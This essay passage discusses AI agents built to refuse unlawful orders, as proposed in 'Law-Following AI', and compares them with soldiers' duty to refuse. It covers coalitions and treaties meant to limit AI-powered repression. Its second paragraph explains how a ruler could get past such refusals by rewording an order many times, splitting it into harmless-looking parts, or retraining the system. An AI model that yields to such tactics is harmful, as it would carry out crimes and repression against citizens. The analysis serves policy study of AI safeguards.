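*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, whoever gives them. German soldiers have had a similar duty since 1956 not to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. If AI agents were built with this duty, a ruler would gain less by using them to replace soldiers who might refuse.

Machines may refuse unlawful orders less reliably than people, because a ruler can keep rewording the order. If a system refuses 90 percent of the time and each rewording gets an independent answer, there is an 88 percent chance that it will obey at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated requests are less likely to work on soldiers, who remember the first one and talk to one another. A ruler might also divide the order into parts that look harmless, or retrain the system.

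Machines that follow the law would also enforce bad laws. The French law that took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 was valid, and the courts of the time upheld Mississippi's literacy tests. The commanders who let the crowd pass in Leipzig in 1989 were not simply applying East German law, and a machine guided only by that law might have fired on the crowd.

### When rivals do not follow

A country that limits its use of armed machines may fall behind a rival that does not. The risk is smaller for police than for armies, since keeping human officers on the streets gives a rival no military advantage. But a ban on domestic use leaves the machines in the government's hands. Requiring a person to approve every shot would protect citizens better, but could slow the army down in a war.

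Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and technology and requires its members to reject AI-powered repression. Governments would have a reason to keep that commitment as long as they needed the coalition more than they wanted freedom from its rules. A member with a long lead in AI might not need the coalition.

Rivals could also make agreements directly with each other. Forethought suggests that they grow at the same pace, watch each other and respond to small violations before either side can win outright. It cites the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which used satellites and inspections to check compliance. They limited both arsenals for decades, but the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.
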